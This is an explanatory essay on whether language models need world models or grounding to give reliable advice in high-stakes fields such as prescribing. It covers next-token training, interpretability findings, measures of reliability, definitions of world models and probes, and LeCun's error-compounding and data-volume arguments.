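# Do language models need world models or grounding to be reliable in high-stakes use?

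## How language models produce answers, and what reliability requires

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict how a text continues by training on a very large body of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such networks. Doctors have adopted language models quickly. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a study of the harm that AI medical advice could do, reports that 66 per cent of American physicians use them.

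Researchers disagree about whether anyone should rely on language models for decisions such as what to prescribe. Some argue that predicting text is not enough, and that a system needs a world model (a representation of how the relevant part of the world works) or grounding (a connection between its words and the things or records they are about) before people should trust its advice. Judging that argument requires some knowledge of how the models work and a definition of reliability precise enough to test.

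### Predicting the next token

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, each with a number in a fixed list. The list for Apertus, a family of models that Swiss universities publish with the training data and methods, has 131,072 text entries (Xu, Turki and colleagues, *Apertus 1.5*, 2026). Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every entry on the list.

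Suppose the text so far is "The patient is allergic to". The network might give "penicillin" a probability of 0.2 and "gravity" a probability very near zero. During training, an algorithm computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next in the document. The penalty is about 1.6 for a probability of 0.2 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The algorithm then slightly adjusts the network's billions of parameters in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. The first Apertus models were trained on 15 trillion tokens in this way. *RLP* (2025), a paper on training objectives, traces next-token prediction back to Claude Shannon's 1951 work and describes it as still the standard method.

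To write an answer, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product of many small predictions, each conditional on everything before it:

p(x₁ … xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

Training penalizes a model no more for predicting a false sentence than for predicting a true one that is equally common in the training documents.

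### The network's internal activity

The training task specifies what the network must output, but not how to compute it. The network processes text through many layers of computation, and the numbers these layers produce between input and output are its internal activity. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) explains the two main components. Attention layers move information from one token position to another, so a word early in a patient's history can affect a prediction many lines later. Multi-layer perceptrons process the information at each position.

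Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced some of this activity in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. They gave it the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it correctly completed with "Austin". They found a group of internal features representing Texas that was active between the input "Dallas" and the output "Austin". When they suppressed these features and switched on the ones for California, the model's answer changed to "Sacramento". The answer therefore depended partly on the intermediate step of identifying the state, and not only on a memorized phrase, although the researchers also found a parallel shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin.

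In a second experiment, a model wrote rhyming couplets, and features for the rhyming word "rabbit" were often active before it began the line ending in that word. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that suppressing these features led the model to write a different line, which ended in "habit". So a model trained to predict one token at a time can select a word several tokens before writing it. These results come from selected cases, so they show that this can happen, but it is less clear how often it does. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in about half of the poems they examined, and they estimate that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

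### Training after prediction

A model trained only to predict the next token, called a base model, makes a poor adviser. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on the training that follows, gives the example of asking a base model for the capital of France. The model may reply with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because one quiz question tends to follow another in its training documents.

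Developers turn the base model into an assistant in further stages. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on example requests paired with good responses. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but on text that shows the behaviour they want. In preference tuning, they push the model towards answers that are rated more highly by people, or by a second network that imitates people's judgements. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards moves further from the original task, because it maximises the expected score of the model's own answers instead of the probability of text someone else wrote. The model writes several complete attempts at a problem, a program checks each result, such as whether a sum is correct or code passes its tests, and the training algorithm makes the token choices behind the successful attempts more probable.

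Models that go through this last kind of training usually write a reasoning trace before the answer, as *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes. The model can then use the trace when generating each later token. Users can switch this thinking mode on or off in Apertus 1.5, and Xu and colleagues report that switching it on raised mathematics scores by up to 20 points for the smaller of their two models. But in their trials, training on reasoning traces lowered scores for following instructions by 12 to 14 points, mostly because about a quarter of the traces degenerated into repetition.

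"It only predicts the next word" is a fair description of the output, which the model still produces one token at a time. But it leaves out the training stages in which a grader or a checking program scored whole answers, and the intermediate steps in the model's computation, such as Texas.

However, Verma found that reinforcement learning, at least on a small budget, mostly made the base model better at what it could already do. Accuracy on the first attempt rose by about two points, while the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three. A checker can also measure the wrong thing. In one of Verma's runs, the training score stayed at 0.50 while the proportion of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent. And many important medical questions have no checker. A program that can mark an examination answer cannot establish whether a particular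 patient would have done better on another drug.

### Four requirements of reliability

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long treated reliability as more than a success rate. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to AI agents, meaning language models that act through software tools. They measure consistency, robustness, predictability and safety separately from accuracy. For judging advice in a field like medicine, it is convenient to combine consistency and robustness into one requirement and add accuracy, which makes four requirements with predictability and safety.

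**Average accuracy** is the share of cases the system gets right. It is the easiest to measure and the most widely reported. In *Critique of impure reason*, a review of medical language models, Sim and Chen (2025) observe that evaluations focus on accuracy and similar scores, often on licensing exam questions.

**Stability under distribution shift** means that performance holds up when the cases in use differ from those in training or testing. Rabanser and colleagues test a mild shift by rewording the instructions, then divide the new accuracy by the old. A system whose accuracy falls from 90 to 72 per cent scores 0.8. Wu and colleagues used 100 medical cases and had specialists choose ten changes of detail for each that should not have affected the advice. Every model they tested did worse on the altered versions. A new hospital, or a drug released after training, would be a harsher test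 than either.

A language model can give different answers to the same question on different occasions. In *The Clinicians' Guide to Large Language Models*, Roustan and Bastardot (2025) warn doctors to check for this. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency on a task with the formula (2p − 1)², where p is the proportion of repeated attempts that succeed. The score is 1 if the attempts always succeed or always fail, 0 if half succeed, and only 0.36 if four in five succeed.

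**Limits on the worst errors** concern how bad a mistake can be. The safety score in the same paper is 1 minus the product of a violation's probability and its average severity. Rabanser and colleagues leave this score out of their overall average, which would otherwise hide the danger of a system that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 per cent.

**Recognising ignorance** means that the system signals which of its answers are doubtful. This requires both calibration and discrimination. A system is calibrated if, for example, about 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are right. It discriminates if its right answers tend to carry higher confidence than its wrong ones. A system that attaches "80 per cent" to every answer, and is right 80 per cent of the time, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a doctor choose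 which answers to check. Across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably. Discrimination had generally improved on simulated customer-service tasks but not on a set of general research tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

### Two systems that are each right 98 times in 100

Two imaginary prescribing systems each write 100 prescriptions and get 98 right. System A's two errors are mild, such as leaving "take with food" out of the instructions for a tablet, which then upsets the patient's stomach. System B twice prescribes penicillin to a patient with a known and potentially fatal allergy to it.

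Accuracy cannot distinguish System A from System B. A severity score can, but the size of the gap depends on how the score weights errors. With the weights that Rabanser and colleagues use, 0.25 for a minor violation and 1 for a grave one, System A scores 0.995 and System B 0.98. That gap is small, given that System A's errors cause two upset stomachs per hundred prescriptions and System B's cause two deaths. If a death counts as 10,000 times worse than an upset stomach, the expected harm per hundred prescriptions is 2 units for System A and 20,000 for System B. Someone has to choose the weights, because test results cannot supply them.

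It also matters where the errors fall. Suppose two patients in every hundred have the allergy, and System B is wrong for all of them and right for everyone else. A random test of 100 patients would include no allergic patient about 13 per cent of the time, and System B would then score 100 per cent. If a system makes no fatal errors in n cases, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its fatal error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that fatal errors are rarer than one in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 cases without one. Wu and colleagues also note that expert review of sampled cases cannot systematically detect rare, severe failures. They had specialists rate thousands of possible actions in advance as mildly, moderately or severely harmful to take or to omit.

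By that measure, the individual systems' recommendations could cause severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases, depending on the system, if someone followed them as a complete plan. Over 80 per cent of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a critical test, though the automatic grader was strict about anything left implicit. Real failures of this kind are therefore more often like failing to mention the allergy than like System B's penicillin error.

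Now suppose that System B flags ten prescriptions in every hundred as doubtful, always including its two fatal errors, and that a pharmacist checks all ten. No fatal error reaches a patient, and System B is arguably the better of the two. Flagging doubtful answers can make up for a good deal of inaccuracy, provided that someone checks them.

### What makes a domain high-stakes

A domain is high-stakes when errors are serious or irreversible, rare cases matter a great deal, and feedback is slow or missing. Prescribing has all of these features. A reaction to penicillin can kill within the hour. The standard drug is wrong for a small minority of patients, who most need the prescriber's care. A doctor may hear about a poor choice weeks later or never, since the patient recovers anyway or goes elsewhere, and nobody sees what the other drug would have done.

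A faulty program, by contrast, often fails its tests in seconds, and the programmer restores the earlier version. The same quick check makes reinforcement learning work so well on code. Developers therefore have the least to train models on in the domains with the poorest feedback.

The required reliability also depends on how closely people supervise the system. Rabanser and colleagues remark that an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working alone. For comparison, they cite a target in American aviation of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Human review becomes a weaker safeguard as a system's record improves, because people check its work less carefully. Wu and colleagues warn that high accuracy can therefore make the remaining errors more dangerous.

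### Necessity and sufficiency

The claim that language models need a world model or grounding to be reliable is a claim of necessity. It means that any system that meets the four requirements in a high-stakes domain must have one or the other, so a single reliable system with neither would refute it. The claim of sufficiency is that having a world model or grounding makes a system reliable, and a system that has one and still makes intolerable errors would refute it. Either claim can be true without the other, and both can be false even if world models help a great deal.

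Preventing errors like System B's two fatal ones requires a connection to an accurate record, but not a rich world model. A simple program that compares each prescription with the patient's recorded allergies would stop both errors without representing how the immune system works. Conversely, a system with a flawless model of pharmacology could still harm the patient if it had never seen the chart.

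A world model could be necessary for reliability in logic or only in practice. It isn't logically necessary, because a table listing the right treatment for every possible patient would be reliable without modelling anything. But no one could compile such a table. The serious version of the claim is that no system people could build will handle unfamiliar patients well unless it represents how treatments affect patients.

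It is also unclear where the world model is supposed to be. It may be inside the language model, as a pattern in its internal activity that training produced without anyone designing it. The Texas features are a very small example of a represented fact, though they don't model how anything changes. The world model may instead be a separate system that the language model or the doctor can consult, such as a network trained on patient records to predict how a patient's condition will develop under each possible treatment.

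The distinction between internal and separate world models affects what counts as evidence. To find an internal one, researchers have to examine the language model's activity and intervene on it, as Lindsey and colleagues did. They can test a separate one directly by comparing its predictions with what happened to patients. The possible failures also differ, since a language model may have an accurate internal representation but use a shortcut to produce a given answer, or it may misreport a separate model's correct prediction. Because a world model can be separate, showing that a language model has no adequate internal one would be a reason to build one alongside it, but would not show that language models are unfit for medicine.

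## What counts as a world model

The Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik described the idea in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943). He suggested that an organism carries in its head a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions. The organism can then try out alternatives, pick the best and prepare for situations before they arise. According to the Science Museum Group's biography of Craik, the book introduced the concept of mental models.

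Craik used "model" to mean a physical system that works in the same way as the process it imitates, in the respects that matter at the time. It need not look like that process. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, for example, used pulleys and levers to add oscillations of different frequencies, so that the sum rose and fell with the tide. To use such a model, a person translates the situation into the model's terms, lets the model run, and translates the result back. An engineer follows these steps to calculate whether a planned bridge will bear a train, without having to build it first. Craik added that a model always differs from the process it imitates in some respect, so it must break down somewhere.

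Craik's phrase covers both the world and the organism's actions, but current usage often leaves one out. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) calls the term "surprisingly ambiguous" because researchers apply it to video generators, learned simulators and many other kinds of predictor. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (Mitchell, 2025) explains how the computer scientist Jacob Andreas orders world models by the questions they can answer, using the solar system as an example. A lookup table can answer only questions whose answers are stored in it. A map shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, also shows where the planets will be tomorrow. Only a simulator that includes gravity can show how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were heavier.

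### Three senses, from weakest to strongest

In the weakest sense, a world model is a representation of the current state of some part of the world. A system that has read a long medical record has one if its internal activity keeps track of facts about the patient, such as a penicillin allergy and failing kidneys. This kind of world model need not include anything about what happens next.

A transition model adds change. If s is the state now, a is an action and s′ is the next state, a transition model gives the probability

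p(s′ | s, a)

for every combination of the three. In medicine, this would be the probability of each condition the patient might be in tomorrow, given today's condition and today's drug. By feeding each predicted state back in, a planner can follow a whole course of treatment before anyone starts it. Zhu distinguishes such action-conditioned models from passive ones, which learn only how situations usually unfold. A passive model might forecast that a patient will deteriorate, but it could not compare two drugs.

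A causal model predicts what would happen if someone intervened to set the action from outside. The usual notation is p(s′ | s, do(a)). This looks almost the same as the transition formula, but the two can give different numbers. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (Kori and Russo, 2026) gives the conditions under which they agree. Either the actions in the data must have been random, or the state s must include everything that influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. Each action must also have some chance of occurring in each state. Otherwise the transition formula is "only a predictive conditional". For example, if doctors gave a strong drug mostly to the sickest patients, and the records do not show how sick they were, a model could correctly predict that patients on the drug do badly even though the drug helps them. A causal model in its fullest form also answers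 counterfactual questions, such as whether a patient who died would have lived on a different drug.

The transition formula alone is too easy to satisfy. *From Tokens to States* (2026) shows that every language model fits it. The state is the text so far, the action is the choice of the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. The prediction is then always correct, but it is about a document rather than a patient. A useful definition has to specify which world is being modeled and exclude such trivial cases.

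### A definition based on internal activity

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, define a world model in the weakest sense and leave actions to future work. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner uses a network to turn camera images of a real living room into motor commands. A person could simplify the room to a floor plan with a dot for the robot's position. The network contains a world model, in their sense, if some simple function of its internal activity gives the position of that dot.

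In symbols, let w be a state of the world, α the observation, f₁ the part of the network up to some layer, and g the simple function. Let φ be the simplification that a person would make by looking at the room directly. The condition is

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

at least approximately, for all the relevant states w. There are two routes from the room to the floor plan, one through the camera and the network and the other through the person, and they must arrive at the same place.

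The function g has to be simple because a sufficiently complex g could compute the robot's position from the raw camera image. Its success would then not be evidence of anything about the network.

### Probes and their controls

Researchers usually look for a suitable g by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the fact of interest from the network's activations at one layer. They train it on many inputs for which they already know the fact, then test it on new inputs. A linear probe, the most common kind, can only compute a weighted sum of the activations.

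A high score on this test is hard to interpret by itself, as Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method. The probe may have learned the answers from its own training examples. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, assigned a random label to each word and trained the same probe to predict the labels, which it could do only by memorizing them. A nonlinear probe identified parts of speech with 97.3 per cent accuracy and predicted the random labels with 92.8 per cent accuracy, a gap of only 4.5 points. Linear probes generally showed a larger gap.

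Even a linear probe can succeed on a network that has learned nothing. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) simulated a world with two hidden variables and fed it through networks with random, untrained weights. Once the networks were about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both variables almost perfectly. They therefore propose a stricter test that measures how much of the variation in the network's activity the hidden variables account for. The share was about 20 per cent in a random network 1,024 units wide and 99 per cent in a network trained to report the two variables with a penalty on large weights. On their tests, six image models fell between these extremes. They did not test language models, but the warning about wide networks applies to those models too.

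A failed probe also proves little. As *Excess Separability* (2026) notes, it shows only that a linear function cannot recover the property from the layer the researchers chose.

### Excluding trivial cases

Li and colleagues add further conditions, which they illustrate with a network from *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017). The network was trained on 82 million Amazon product reviews, only to predict the next byte, which is roughly the next character. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favourable. A simple threshold on this "sentiment neuron" classified film reviews with 92.3 per cent accuracy, and using all 4,096 units raised the accuracy to only 92.9 per cent. In this example, the world is the reviewers and their feelings, the observation is the written review, and g is about as simple as a function can be,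 because it uses a single number.

A world model counts as learned only if no equally simple function could read the same information directly from the input. Li and colleagues point out that statistics of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of geography, so finding geography inside a language model does not show that the network learned it. Whether a model counts as learned can also depend on how the input is represented. A linear function of a review's raw bytes probably can't reveal its sentiment, but Radford and colleagues cite an earlier classifier, based on runs of up to three words, that reached 91.9 per cent accuracy on the same film reviews. Arguably, much of what their network had to learn was how bytes make up favourable and unfavourable words.

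The world model must also be emergent, meaning that the training task did not directly require it. If developers train a network to label reviews as favourable or unfavourable, we should expect its activity to contain the label. The sentiment neuron is emergent because its network was trained to predict the next character of a review, which seldom reveals the reviewer's opinion.

Finally, the model should be causal, meaning that changing it changes the output accordingly. (This sense of "causal" concerns the network's own workings, while the earlier one concerned the outside world.) Belinkov regards the lack of such evidence as a main limitation of probing, since a probe may find information that the network never uses. When Radford and colleagues fixed the sentiment neuron at its positive or negative extreme, the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews to match, although some of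 the negative ones still contained positive sentences. Lindsey and colleagues ran the same type of test when they replaced Texas with California.

Li and colleagues suspect that in general-purpose systems we can hope to find only a local world model, one that operates on some range of inputs. If so, evidence that a language model represents patients accurately from hospital discharge letters would not establish that it does so from a parent's anxious message.

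Performance is deliberately not one of these conditions. Li and colleagues imagine a program that stores every sequence of moves in tic-tac-toe and the resulting board. It would predict the next board perfectly, yet they think it unhelpful to say that the program has a model of the game. *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) makes a related formal point. If two solutions fit the data perfectly, task performance cannot be used to tell which, if either, has recovered the hidden variables that produced the data.

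### A definition based on behaviour

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead examine only the model's outputs. They consider worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as board games and street networks. A history is the sequence of moves so far, and a continuation is a sequence that might follow. The model "allows" a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above a small threshold, such as 1 per cent. The model has recovered the world if, after every history, it allows exactly the continuations that the rules permit.

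Vafa and colleagues prove that a model meets this standard if and only if it is always right about which single moves are legal next. They use a game they call cumulative Connect-4 to show that a model can be nearly always right about the next move without coming close to recovering the world.

The game uses a grid with seven columns and n rows. Players take turns dropping disks into any column that still has room, and they continue until the grid is full, whether or not anyone gets four in a row. The state is the number of disks in each column. With 1,000 rows, each column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 disks, which makes 1,001⁷ possible states. A move is illegal only if its column is full, and 1,000⁷ of the states have no full column. The share of states in which every move is legal is therefore

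(1,000 / 1,001)⁷ ≈ 0.993

A model that gives each column a probability of one in seven, whatever has happened in the game, cannot produce an illegal move in 99.3 per cent of states. But its output is the same for every board, so it contains no information about the board.

Longer continuations can reveal differences between states that tests of the next move alone miss. For example, an empty grid and one with 998 disks in its first column, which leaves room for two more, both allow any single move. Both also allow two consecutive moves in the first column, but only the empty grid allows a third. If the description of such a world has no redundant states, some continuation always separates two different states, though it may be long.

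Vafa and colleagues therefore use two kinds of test. The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state, such as playing column 1 then column 2, and playing column 2 then column 1. The same continuations should be possible after both. A pair scores 1 if every continuation the model allows after the first history is also allowed after the second, and 0 otherwise. The average over many pairs is the compression precision.

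The distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states. It considers continuations that are valid after the first history but not the second, each ending at the move that makes the difference. Distinction recall is the proportion of these continuations that the model also allows after only the first history. Distinction precision is the proportion of the continuations the model allows after only the first history that are in fact valid after only that history.

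The uniform guesser treats all histories alike, so it gets a perfect compression score and a distinction recall of zero. A model that treated every history as unique might separate different states well but fail to recognise when two histories lead to the same state.

### When the definitions disagree

The tic-tac-toe table would pass the behavioural test, since its predictions are never wrong, but Li and colleagues deny that it has a world model. A network can also represent the current state internally and still fail the test. Vafa and colleagues trained a network on directions for taxi routes through Manhattan. A linear probe could read the current intersection from the network's activity 91 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for an untrained network. But the trained network's compression precision was only 0.10, meaning that it usually allowed different continuations after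 two routes that had reached the same intersection with the same destination ahead.

The probe result is good evidence of a world model under the first definition, but it is incomplete because Vafa and colleagues did not change the represented location to see whether the directions changed with it. The network clearly fails to meet their own definition. Both results can hold because a network can represent its location and still choose its next move partly by other rules of thumb. The behavioural failure matters more to someone deciding whether to rely on a system. The internal evidence is most useful for judging whether good behaviour is likely to extend to untested cases.

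The philosopher Cameron Yetman (2025) combines the two kinds of evidence in *Representation in large language models*. Yetman holds that an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can use the information, and using it helps cause behaviour that holds up when conditions change slightly. Such behaviour can still be wrong, so a system can have a world model even in this demanding sense and remain unreliable. For example, a visitor to Toronto who has an accurate map but always holds it the wrong way round will consistently get lost.

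### What each sense could contribute to reliability

Average accuracy may require very little modelling, as the uniform guesser shows. The imaginary System B, which gave penicillin to the two patients allergic to it, had a similar defect. It failed to distinguish patients with the allergy from patients without it, who need the same treatment most of the time but different treatments in the cases that matter most.

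A good representation of the patient's current state would help most with stability and with the worst errors. Compression here means giving the same advice when the same patient's history arrives in a different order or in different words. Wu and colleagues tested something close to this by having specialists make irrelevant changes to the cases. Distinction means changing the advice when two records differ only in one decisive fact, such as an allergy. Developers can test both without examining the network's internals, although real patients do not have a short list of states and rules to score the answers against.

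A transition model would help with treatments that unfold over several steps, where the danger lies in a combination or sequence. It could also make a system more stable under distribution shift, if the rules of change it has learned still hold for patients unlike those in its training data. Choosing between treatments would require a causal model, which would also protect against shifts in who receives each treatment. If a hospital starts giving the strong drug to mildly ill patients too, predictions that relied on the old link between the drug and severe illness will fail, but a correct estimate of the drug's effect on each kind of patient should still hold.

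A system can have any of the three without being able to recognise what it doesn't know. A transition model produces probabilities, which can help, but they may be badly calibrated. If Craik was right that every model breaks down somewhere, the system also needs a way to detect when a patient falls outside the range where its model works.

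## The arguments that predicting text is not enough

The best-known critic of language models is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and spent 12 years as chief AI scientist at Meta. He has since founded AMI Labs, which builds world models. In a talk in Paris in July 2026, he called language models useful but said they would not get us to real intelligence (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued for even longer that people should not trust such systems, because they do not keep track of the situations they describe.

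Most of LeCun's claims are about human-level intelligence, but a system could fall well short of that and still give reliable advice about drugs. His arguments apply to medicine only if their premises hold for the knowledge and errors that matter there.

### A small error rate over a long answer

LeCun's most quoted argument is about length. In slides for a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), he supposes that each token has some probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

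P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e, the error rate per token, is 0.01, the formula gives a 100-token answer a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, chance of being correct. Miranda (2026) calculates in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that this chance halves about every 70 tokens at that error rate, and about every 700 tokens if e is 0.001. For a 10,000-token answer to be correct at least half the time, e would have to be no more than about 7 in 100,000. LeCun describes the problem in his slides as "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

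Miranda accepts the algebra but questions its premises that every token carries the same risk of error, that errors are independent, and that an answer never recovers from one. LeCun has conceded part of this, calling independence "a very strong assumption" in a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

Independence actually matters less than it seems to. Let eᵢ be the probability that token i takes the answer off course, given that every earlier token was acceptable. The probability that the whole answer is correct is then exactly

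P(correct) = (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × … × (1 − eₙ)

whether or not the errors are independent. If eᵢ never falls below some fixed level, this product goes to zero as the answer gets longer. But the risk might fall as the answer proceeds and the context settles what comes next. If it were 0.01 at the first token, a quarter of that at the second, a ninth at the third and so on, the chance of a correct answer would stay above 98 per cent at any length. So the real disagreement is about whether the risk per token stays up, and about what counts as leaving the set of correct answers.

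### Where the errors fall

Many tokens carry almost no risk. After "take one tablet twice a", the next word is hardly in doubt, whereas the name of the drug a few words earlier was a real decision. Arbuzov, Shvets and Bei (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, therefore split an answer into k key tokens, with a high error rate, and n − k others, with a very low one:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

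Suppose a 1,000-token answer has 50 key tokens, each with a 1 per cent risk of error, and every other token has a risk of one in 100,000. The answer is then fully correct about 60 per cent of the time. If every token had a 1 per cent risk, it would be fully correct about 4 times in 100,000.

This picture is more plausible than LeCun's, but the evidence for it is indirect. Arbuzov and colleagues draw together earlier studies and do not measure where errors occur. Their estimate that 5 to 10 per cent of tokens are key comes largely from work on which tokens depend on distant context, and those may not be the tokens that models get wrong. They also assume that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the answer, so that reliability falls slowly or levels off. Judging by simple counting, I expect treatment plans to fit that assumption badly, because each added drug is another decision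 and has to be compatible with all the other drugs. Five drugs make 10 pairs that might interact, and ten drugs make 45.

Arbuzov and colleagues add that once a model makes a serious mistake, what it writes next tends to be consistent with that mistake. Errors therefore cluster in fewer answers, so for a given average error rate, more answers are entirely correct. The consistency also makes the wrong answers harder to spot, since a plan based on a mistaken diagnosis may otherwise be coherent.

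### Whether a model can recover

The assumption that errors are permanent has held up worst. *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, points out that a model reasoning in writing can reach a wrong estimate and then correct it before finishing, so the probability of error can rise and then fall within one answer.

Miranda proposes a simple way to represent this. At each step the system is either on track or off track. If it is on track, it goes off with probability e, and if it is off track, it returns with probability r. Over a long answer, the chance of being on track settles at

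r / (e + r)

With e at 0.01 and r at 0.05, the chance is about 83 per cent after both 100 and 10,000 steps. When r is zero, the formula reduces to LeCun's. Miranda suggests testing which of the two curves fits real systems that work with a proof checker, but does not report results.

There is reason to expect r to be low in a model trained only on documents, because it trains by continuing text that people wrote but in use continues its own text, mistakes included. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Published documents seldom show an author discovering an error partway through and starting again, so the model has few examples of recovery to learn from. Reinforcement learning changes this because it also rewards attempts that went wrong partway but still ended correctly.

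Apertus 1.5 scored higher in mathematics when it wrote several thousand extra tokens of reasoning before answering. This is hard to reconcile with LeCun's formula, which assumes a fixed and permanent risk of error per token. Under that formula, the extra tokens should have made its answers worse. Taking the most common answer from several attempts also helps. Arbuzov and colleagues cite an experiment in which this raised scores on a set of school mathematics problems by 17.9 points. It works when the mistakes differ between attempts. If a model has learned the wrong fact about a drug interaction, it will probably repeat it every time, and the most common answer will be wrong.

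Long tasks are the most direct test of whether a model drifts steadily off course as it generates text, because a model that did so from its first hundred tokens could not complete them. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models complete half of a set of mostly software tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour.

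But a 50 per cent success rate is not reassuring in medicine. If, for illustration, failures occurred at a constant rate during a task, which is another form of LeCun's assumption, a system that succeeds half the time on 27-hour tasks would succeed 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of up to about 23 minutes, and 99.9 per cent of the time only on tasks of up to about two minutes. Errors can therefore compound slowly enough for a system to do impressive work and still make it too unreliable for work in which one failure is intolerable.

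LeCun could reply that the systems that succeed have already had their major redesign. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that systems that generate many candidate answers and use a second network to choose among them are no longer pure language models. That is a reasonable definition, but a hospital would be choosing between whole systems, and what their parts are called makes no difference to the patient. LeCun's account of what these systems do well has also changed. His 2024 slides listed reasoning, planning and mathematics among the things language models were not good for. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he said in Seoul in October 2026 that they excel at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, and that most information about the real world is much less predictable.

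### What changes without a checker

Mathematics and programming are also alike in that a computer can check a proof or run a program, as LeCun and Manyika discuss. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). They presumably made a great many mistakes, but none of these matters if the final proof passes the check.

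The benefit of making many attempts depends heavily on the checker. Suppose each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of being correct. Among 500 independent attempts, there is a 99.3 per cent chance that at least one is correct, and a perfect checker will find it. If the checker also accepts 5 per cent of the bad attempts, it will pass on average about 5 correct attempts and 25 incorrect ones, so an accepted answer has only about a one in six chance of being right. Without a checker, the user has no way to choose among the 500 answers.

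Medicine is nearer to the last two cases. A treatment plan can't be tested by compiling it, as code can. Hospitals do have partial checkers, such as software that compares a prescription with the patient's allergies, the usual dose range and known drug interactions. These programs find errors in what someone has written down, but they are much less able to find omissions, which made up most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found.

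A language model can still reread and revise its plan before anyone acts on it, so at the bedside Miranda's r does not fall to zero until someone does something irreversible. Doctors deal with this partly by choosing reversible steps, such as starting with a low dose, measuring the response and adjusting. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues, 2026) argues that world models have their main advantage here. A world model explicitly predicts the next state, so a later measurement can contradict the prediction and prompt a correction. Explicit predictions do seem valuable for this, but a language model can make them too. It can write down the potassium level it expects tomorrow and compare that with the laboratory's result.

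### How much of the world is in text

LeCun's other main argument is that a young child takes in far more data through sight than a language model gets from text. In his 2024 slides, he estimates that a language model is trained on 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the child's two million optic nerve fibres each carry about ten bytes a second, they have carried about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bytes in that time, some 50 times as much as the text. LeCun infers that most human knowledge comes from observing and acting in the world, and that a system trained only on text will lack it.

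That ratio no longer holds. In an interview that IT之家 reported in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), LeCun put the text at 20 to 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each, and the optic nerve at two megabytes a second, a tenth of his earlier figure. Each now comes to roughly 100 terabytes. He still concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. Since a fifty-fold change in the ratio did not change his conclusion, the conclusion presumably did not depend much on the ratio.

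Bytes are a poor measure of knowledge. A child who looks at a blank wall for a minute receives about 120 megabytes of visual data by LeCun's later estimate, but learns almost nothing after the first second. The sentence "Penicillin can kill people who are allergic to it" takes about 50 bytes and condenses the experience of many doctors. Fridman made a similar point to LeCun in 2024 when he suggested that language is already highly compressed.

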